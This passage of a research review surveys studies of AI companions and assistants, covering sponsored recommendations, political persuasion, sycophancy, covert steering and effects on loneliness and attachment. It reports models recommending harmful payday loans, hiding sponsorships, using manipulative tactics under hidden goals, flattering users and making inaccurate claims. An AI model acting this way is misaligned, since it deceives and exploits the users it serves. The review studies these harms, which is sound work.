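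Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. These differences are far larger than any in the e-book experiment, where Claude Opus 4.5 sold about as well as the rest. This is probably because the e-book instructions were firmer and promoting a random book did the customer little harm.

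On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The gap could reflect consideration for people with less money or an attempt to charge the rich more. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models each customer's wealth and the commission the company would earn. The recommendations depended more consistently on wealth than on commission, which fits the first explanation better.

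When a customer asked to book a particular airline, the models often brought up the sponsor's flight unprompted. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, but the models did not disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of these cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, almost never disclosed that it was sponsored.

The most relevant result for companions concerns payday loans, which are short-term, very high-cost loans. A simulated customer in serious financial trouble asked ten models for advice. The models had instructions to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Nine of them recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of cases, so a model can generally follow a sponsor's instructions and still leave out a harmful product. People tell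 companions about money troubles, so a companion sponsored by a lender could identify which users to target with loans.

Wu and colleagues measured how models respond to a company's instructions, and no real customer bought anything. Many models promoted the sponsor less when told to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly promoted it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

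Users who suspect they are being steered can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request for a comparison table, about thirty tokens long, removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The request gave no such protection against harmful products. It also depends on the user treating the conversation as shopping, and few people would think to ask for a table when a companion they confide in mentions something that might help them sleep.

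### Sellers with a personality

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) varied the chatbot's personality, which none of these experiments did, and measured donations instead of purchases. Its 360 participants each talked for three minutes to a GPT-4o chatbot collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

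The chatbot's personality made no significant difference to how much people gave. Pessimistic chatbots raised very slightly more than optimistic ones, a difference on the border of significance. They did so even though people found the pessimistic ones less competent and felt worse after talking to them. With about 45 people per personality, the experiment could have missed small effects. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any of the eight chatbots persuaded anyone.

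People who felt closer to the chatbot gave more. Genç and colleagues measured closeness with seven pictures of two circles that overlap by increasing amounts, and each step towards greater overlap was associated with an extra €1 donated. Participants rated their closeness after deciding what to give, so this result doesn't show that attachment led them to give more. Donating may have made them feel warmer towards the chatbot, or generous people may feel close to anyone who asks for a donation.

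*Friend vs. Sales Assistant*, a study by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, comes closest to testing a chatbot that sells products while acting as a friend. A thousand people in Germany watched a video of a chatbot recommending a raincoat, either as a supportive friend or as a shop's sales assistant. Those who saw the friend reported a higher likelihood of buying the raincoat than those who saw the sales assistant.

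However, the sales assistant also wore a uniform and warned of limited stock, so it may have put people off. Participants did not rate their relationship with the friendly version significantly higher, so friendship is an unlikely explanation for the result. They also only watched a conversation and said what they intended to do. Experiments on beliefs have tested more directly whether warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive.

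### Selling inside companion apps

Companion apps already sell to their users in ways that make spending hard to track. Every app Rauh and colleagues audited had its own currency, which users buy with real money and spend on things like items for the character or better replies. The price in coins obscures the price in dollars, and a user left with a few coins has a reason to buy more to avoid wasting them. One app, Linky, also lets users pay for random draws of cards, some rarer than others, which Rauh and colleagues classify as gambling.

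Chen and Hiniker argue that if a companion can make people feel guilty for leaving, it could use the same pressure to make them pay. This is plausible, but their interviews did not measure spending. In their experiments on goodbyes, De Freitas and colleagues counted extra messages and minutes, not purchases, and people can stay to argue with a clingy chatbot without buying anything.

Searches found no sound experiment in which a companion recommended a product, or sold a gift or upgrade, to someone who had a relationship with it. They also found no independent sales data.

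Sales data for general-purpose assistants are also thin. Modern Retail's *Store of the Future* (2025) reports on a study of real online shops, which found that ChatGPT sent them very few visitors and even fewer buyers. That was in October 2025, before ChatGPT had ads and before personal agents could buy things themselves. Counting visitors also misses anyone who asks ChatGPT which kettle to get and then buys it on Amazon. Salvi and colleagues cite an industry estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025.

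The experiments differ greatly from the situations people fear with companions. They tested an unfamiliar assistant, one short conversation and a cheap product, usually paid for with the researchers' money. A companion's user may have known it for a year and may be deciding on a $300 course of supplements. People might take more care over $300 than over a free e-book, which would make them harder to persuade.

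A person's relationship with a companion could make its recommendations more or less persuasive. Someone may stop checking the recommendations after months of good advice, or start ignoring them after noticing the companion try to sell something three times in a week. To test the effect, researchers could recruit people who already have a companion and randomly assign them to receive the same recommendation from either that companion or an unfamiliar chatbot. Participants would then decide whether to spend their own money on it.

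## Experiments on what people believe

Most people care more about their politics than about which free e-book they get, so changing their political views is a harder test of a chatbot's influence. Researchers have also studied political persuasion most thoroughly. Nearly all the experiments used general-purpose models that participants had no relationship with, and no published experiment appears to have tested a commercial companion on people attached to it.

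### Facts persuade more than personal details

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

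The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. They shifted them 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judging and swaps personal experiences, is the strategy closest to the way a companion talks, and it moved opinions less than the plain instruction to persuade.

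Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. Researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and gave others facts such as age and party as well. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. A companion may have information about a user's divorce and money troubles, which could be more useful for persuasion than their age. Still, the result counts against the idea that a company needs a detailed personal record to change people's minds.

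Models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or nearly three a minute, which is faster than most people could check them. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy replies, such as sounding expert, may partly explain why they were persuasive.

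That model's claims were also less accurate when it was told to use facts, at 62% compared with 78% under other instructions. At 25 claims per conversation, an accuracy of 62% means nine or ten inaccurate claims. A model that has to produce so many facts may run out of accurate ones. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling another model to make up information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

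Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also built a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Because the Llama model is freely available, a companion maker with little money could do the same.

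### Getting people to act

An operator might want users to do something, such as sign a petition, more than it wants them to change their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could persuade people to sign petitions. The study included 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to a model about a petition or, in the control group, about something neutral. The researchers counted them as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

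The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also became more likely to leave a charity donation with the organisation behind the petition instead of switching it to another.

However, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

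These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so a person's opinions may still be related to what they sign. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only eight strategies, so one would have to be above about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. All eight strategies were similarly effective at getting people to sign, which makes any link harder to detect.

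The gap arose partly because the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but raised signing mainly among people who already had. A companion's operator might therefore gain more by prompting users who already agree with it to act than by converting those who don't, and users' conversations about their lives would often reveal who agrees. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

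Newer models also now seem better than people at this kind of persuasion. Earlier pooled studies found little overall difference between AI and people, but in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. Claude Opus 4.6 also did better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. But the canvassers had to type, and much of their skill may lie in their voice and face.

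### Manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulation works better than ordinary argument. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards with one-sided arguments, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, or to pursue the same goal without deceiving people or inventing information.

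In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of replies with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% without them. Both versions changed people's views and got them to sign petitions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. For investments and supplements, the instruction to manipulate increased some changes of belief but not others.

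More manipulation therefore didn't reliably produce more influence. Beliefs changed less when the model appealed to guilt and fear, and more when it attacked opponents or tried to make people distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts of tactics are also uncertain because they were made by an AI model, which agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

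Of the subjects tested, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where people found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues say companionship and romance are among the settings that still need testing.

### Flattery and steering

In all these experiments, someone chose which view the model argued for. A sycophantic chatbot can change people's beliefs without anyone choosing a view, by agreeing with whatever they already think.

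Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how chatbots affect people's political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), with more than 3,000 people and several topics. After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased.

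Flattery and steering have different effects on a population. Suppose 50 people rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and another 50 rate it at 60, and a chatbot moves each person by five points.

| | Average among opponents | Average among supporters | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Chatbot agrees with each user | 35 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Operator steers everyone in favour | 45 | 65 | 55 | 20 |

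Steering could win the operator a vote. Flattery leaves average opinion unchanged but pushes the two sides apart, so a study that measured only the average would miss it. Auditors need a different test for each. They can detect steering by asking a chatbot the same political questions repeatedly and checking whether its answers lean one way, but to detect flattery they have to pose as users with opposing views and compare the answers.

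A sycophantic chatbot can make someone certain of a belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with probability theory. People usually assume that an example they hear, d, reflects how the world is. But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis, h*, were true, which the paper describes as drawing d from p(d|h*).

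Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that a new cycle lane has hurt local shops and that it has made no difference. If it had hurt them, all of them would have lost trade, and if it had made no difference, half would have. A chatbot tells him about five shops that lost trade. If it picked the shops at random, each story doubles the odds of harm, so after five the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. But if it looked only for struggling shops because he had asked about harm, it would have found five either way, and he should still put the probability of harm at 50%.

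The paper tested the theory by having people work out the hidden rule behind number sequences. An ordinary GPT model had the same effect on them as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples of the true rule encountered sequences that contradicted their guess. The experiment shows that the problem can arise without praise or warmth, though political views are more personal than number sequences.

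Companions may be especially prone to flattery. When Kirk and colleagues tested their adjusted Llama models on a standard measure of sycophancy, the score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in their four-week trial. Memory may add to this, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree with users more when they have access to earlier conversations.

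If an operator wanted to change users' political views, a companion that keeps users by agreeing with them would have to start disagreeing, and some users would resist. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Moderates seemed easiest to convince, while some people with extreme views held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern comes from a reading of the conversations and needs a proper test. If it holds, a flattering companion could be most useful for influencing people who are undecided or who already lean the operator's way.

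### Operators can choose a chatbot's politics

A company can change the political slant of a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company can also train the model on different material or restrict the sources the model searches.

In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in posts on X, xAI's social network. xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

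People noticed both episodes quickly because Grok's replies on X were public and the content was extreme. Conversations with a companion are private, so a slight bias in one user's chats would be much harder to spot.

Chinese government rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services, including companions, to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test their models with a bank of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is not supposed to answer and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

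These rules work largely by keeping topics out of the conversation. Persuasion experiments don't measure this. A companion that changes the subject whenever its user mentions the Tiananmen Square killings isn't arguing for anything, but over several years it might still affect what the user knows and thinks worth discussing.

The Grok episodes and the Chinese rules show that operators and governments can control what a chatbot says about politics. They are not evidence that users changed their minds, and in Grok's case many users reacted with ridicule or alarm.

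### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an operator steers a chatbot that people use every week. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two versions for eight weeks. One version was secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other was the ordinary assistant, and some of the people who used it then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

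| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a vote | 1 percentage point (may be chance) | 21 percentage points |

The covert campaign had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, partly because basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the assistant did mention basic income, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

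The rarity of the arguments only partly explains the small effect. Even among people who received them because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably much less persuasive than several minutes of argument. The effect may also fade, since it looked larger among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey than among those who had one in the week before.

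Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

A companion could get around part of the problem, because companion apps already raise subjects unprompted. An operator could create its own openings and spread them over years. But the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views. Someone who chats to a companion for comfort might find it very odd if the companion suddenly brought up tax policy.

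### Whether a bond adds force

In theory, warmth and personal knowledge build trust, and trust makes people easier to persuade. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read that experts wanted to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. They decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts.

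The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its style varied at random. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. The personal version related its points to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal explanations made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. The version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one, and the small difference could be due to chance. Neither feature made people trust the assistant significantly more.

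The style made no detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The losses from warmth and personal explanations are also uncertain, because neither remained significant once the researchers accounted for how both had changed the length and readability of the replies.

This is evidence against the idea that a friendly tone automatically makes a chatbot more convincing. But it doesn't test the effect of friendship, because participants talked to the assistant for only a few minutes, and saying "great question" with an emoji is much less personal than remembering a user's mother's operation.

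An empathetic manner may matter more as a way to hide that a chatbot is trying to persuade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had a chatbot pose as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". Its hidden instructions gave it five minutes to change people's judgments of how immoral an event was, and the paper reports lasting changes. The chatbot combined empathy with moral arguments, so one can't tell how much the empathy contributed.

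Feeling understood can also get people to reveal more. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users. Most believed that a chatbot couldn't care about them or share their feelings, but they still disclosed very sensitive information because it seemed to understand their situation. The interviews didn't cover persuasion. In the political experiments, personal details made the AI only very slightly more persuasive, which suggests that knowing more about someone doesn't by itself make them easy to convince.

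Repeated contact resembles a real relationship more than a warm tone does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and others had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Experiments with a single conversation therefore leave out much of what produces closeness, but this study didn't test whether closeness changes anyone's politics.

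In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who hadn't by 0.021. The difference could easily be due to chance, and even if it is real, both effects are very small. The researchers also didn't assign trust at random, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result. Trust in a useful assistant may also be quite unlike attachment to a companion.

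The four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues could provide better evidence, because it randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of the same model. About half the participants discussed British policy proposals with a model that argued for each one, and rated their support before and after every conversation. All participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. If relationship-seeking behaviour makes a chatbot more persuasive, the warmer versions should have changed people's views more, and the gap should have grown as attachment increased. The published paper doesn't report how opinions changed, but the researchers plan to publish their results on influence separately.

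## Trials of loneliness, mood and attachment

Most people who turn to an AI companion want company, and experiments show that 15 minutes with one eases loneliness. But trials lasting weeks have mostly found little or no lasting benefit. In the largest trial, participants grew sadder about conversations ending, even as they found warm chatbots somewhat less appealing.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

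In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people recruited online to one of five 15-minute activities. Some chatted with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-3, and knew it was an AI. Others chatted with Jessie after being told it was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone doing nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

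| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (may be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot eased loneliness about as much as a conversation with a person did. But the person was a stranger typing in a chat window, and a friend might have helped more. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the chatbot and the stranger. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance, so the chatbot's advantage over YouTube is less certain than its advantage over doing nothing.

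To find out why the companion reduced loneliness, the researchers gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions and randomly assigned 1,381 people to the resulting chatbots. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that avoided emotional replies reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference.

People's sense of being heard averaged 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and it statistically accounted for most of the difference in relief. The researchers didn't randomise that feeling, though, so people who cheered up for some other reason may have rated the chatbot more generously. The assistant was also much colder than ChatGPT usually is. Even so, the experiment suggests that a caring manner produces much of the relief, so a company that made its companion more businesslike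 to prevent attachment might also reduce that relief.

The later journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports a further experiment in which neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone could explain the benefit.

### One week, two weeks, six weeks

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people who chat every day become less lonely, which relief after one conversation doesn't show. For a week, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 version of Jessie that could remember earlier conversations, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt.

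Loneliness fell after each day's conversation with a chatbot, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, but most of the relief had gone by the next day. Loneliness also fell over the week, but about as quickly among people who never used the chatbot. In a later review, De Freitas accepts that the relief is short-lived.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a human peer in a trial first described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025). They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the students who texted a peer became less lonely than they had been at the start, and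 less lonely than the journal writers. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as the journal writers.

This result surprised the researchers, who had thought the AI might help as much as a fellow student, Li says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Both kinds of texting reduced negative moods straight afterwards, and Li told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. So Li's results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues.

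Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the peers' messages, so receiving empathy can't be all that matters over two weeks. The students may have benefited from giving empathy, since they expressed far more of it to their peers than to Sam. Fellow students can also become friends, and a third of the students who had texted a peer exchanged contact details with them at the end.

De Freitas objects to the comparison because the peers had met briefly in person before they began texting, and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may have given the peers an advantage, but it can't explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal, though a lack of memory might. With about 100 students per group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit from Sam, and most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with.

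A further objection is practical, because the peers texted every day at the researchers' request, and a lonely student can't usually count on that. Fisher concludes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions than bots, "but only if we ask people to show up".

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a chatbot over several weeks. The trial randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use Flourish, the wellness app that never used manipulative goodbyes in the audit, or to wait for it. Over six weeks, loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging than those waiting. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

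The gains were small, and none of the differences in change over time would remain statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing so many outcomes. Students on the waiting list had no alternative activity, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something that was supposed to help. Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board, and De Freitas, another co-author, advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who collected the data had no such ties.

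Flourish also encourages its users to contact other people, for example by complimenting someone. If this encouragement reduced loneliness, the trial is better evidence for using a chatbot to prompt human contact than for using one as company. Only a comparison between the full app and a version without the chatbot could show whether it did.

### How a steering vector works

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make warmer and colder versions of one model, then compared them. This comparison isolates the effect of relationship-seeking better than comparing a chatbot with a journal.

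A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, which affect what it writes next. A steering vector is another list of the same length that researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer. If h is the model's list, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is the dose, the next layer receives

h + λv.

With three numbers per token, h might be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and v might be (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). A dose of 0.5 would give (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and a dose of −1 would give (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). A dose of zero leaves the model unchanged.

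To find the vector v, Kirk and colleagues had AI models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then adjusted v, without changing the model itself, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They trained 32 vectors this way and picked one that strongly changed the model's manner with little loss of coherence.

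Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been easier than steering the model, but participants could have overridden them by asking it to behave differently. When simulated users tried this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model, tested at somewhat stronger doses than those in the trials, shifted by less than 0.25 points.

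The vector didn't change warmth alone. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so flattery may be responsible for some of their effects.

### Four weeks with warm and cold models

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults between April and June 2025. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, from −1 to 1, and also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

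The table compares the warm versions (doses above zero) with the cold ones (doses below zero) in the four-week trial. All measures use 100-point scales.

| Measure | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (may be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
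| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |

The warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagement over the month. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation as people tired of them, but slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation.

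Kirk and colleagues call the sadness at the end of the week "separation distress" and use it as their main measure of attachment. It rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose both daily access and a paid daily task. Losing the task might have saddened some of them whichever version they had.

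Most of these effects were strongest at a dose of 0.5. At a dose of 1, people found the model less engaging and became less attached to it, perhaps because they disliked a machine expressing extravagant emotion and claiming human experiences. A company that picked the most engaging level of warmth would therefore also pick the level that produced the most attachment. Typical models released in 2025 were already more than halfway from neutral to a dose of 0.5.

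At the end of the trial, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Goodbyes were most common at the 0.5 dose but also fairly common with the coldest model, so warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

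The warm versions also left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). The margins of error rule out an average effect on emotional health larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

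However, people in both groups talked to an AI, so this result doesn't show that doing so has no effect on health. If the warm and cold versions had helped or harmed people equally, the comparison would have found no difference.

After a month, people assigned to discuss their emotional lives with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, and relied on the AI more, by 8.6 points. Compared with people who had a single session, those who discussed politics did better and those who discussed their feelings did about the same. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have used better. This explanation is tentative because they didn't randomise people between the two trials.

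### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. For example, someone may keep reaching for their phone to scroll long after they have stopped enjoying it.

Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking AI can have the same effect. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting mainly by separation distress. Over the month, people found the warm versions less engaging but felt sadder about the conversations ending.

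Excitement also fades in a good marriage, often while attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a good relationship usually come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, especially by the warm versions.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had gone up or down. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers call this last pattern a signal of dependency forming.

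About a quarter of people would have shown this pattern even if their ratings had gone up or down purely by chance, so the 23% is not a rate of addiction. The difference between randomised groups is better evidence, because chance should affect them equally. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of roughly four percentage points. When people used a warm version and also discussed their emotional lives, as companion users often do, there was one more for every 11.

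Participants also had a fixed schedule of short conversations, so they couldn't talk to the model for as long as they liked. The trial measured how sad people felt and what they intended to do, but it couldn't show whether wanting to talk to the model would have led to heavy use.

### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 981 participants could choose how much to use the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or roughly 11 per person per day.

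The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these measures. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The link with heavy use attracted more attention than the randomised result, but it is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. Someone might spend an hour with ChatGPT after a row with their sister, and the row could explain why they felt worse. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help, but it wouldn't account for a row in the second week.

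Cathy Mengying Fang, who led the study, made a similar point. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that the researchers were wary of people concluding from the findings that more use necessarily causes harm.

The lack of a difference between conditions doesn't prove that ChatGPT is harmless either, because every group used it and the trial had no comparison with people who didn't. With about 109 people in each of the nine combinations, the trial could also have missed small effects. To test whether heavy use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to randomise how much people use the chatbot, for example by limiting some to ten minutes a day and asking others to use it for an hour.

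### Why minutes, days and weeks give different answers

These experiments measured loneliness at different times, so they can all be right even though they seem to disagree about whether AI companions reduce it. Suppose that every evening for a month, a woman's loneliness score falls from 37 to 31 when she talks to her companion, then returns to 37 by the next evening. Comparing her scores before and after each conversation would show a six-point benefit, while comparing her scores before the first and last conversations would show none.

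Relief from loneliness can be worthwhile even if it has to be renewed each day. But a company that advertises a cure would need evidence of lasting relief, and so far that evidence is weak.

The results also depend on what researchers compare the chatbot with. Doing nothing for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so a chatbot could seem effective by comparison without helping much. It is much harder for a chatbot to do better than a fellow student who might become a friend.

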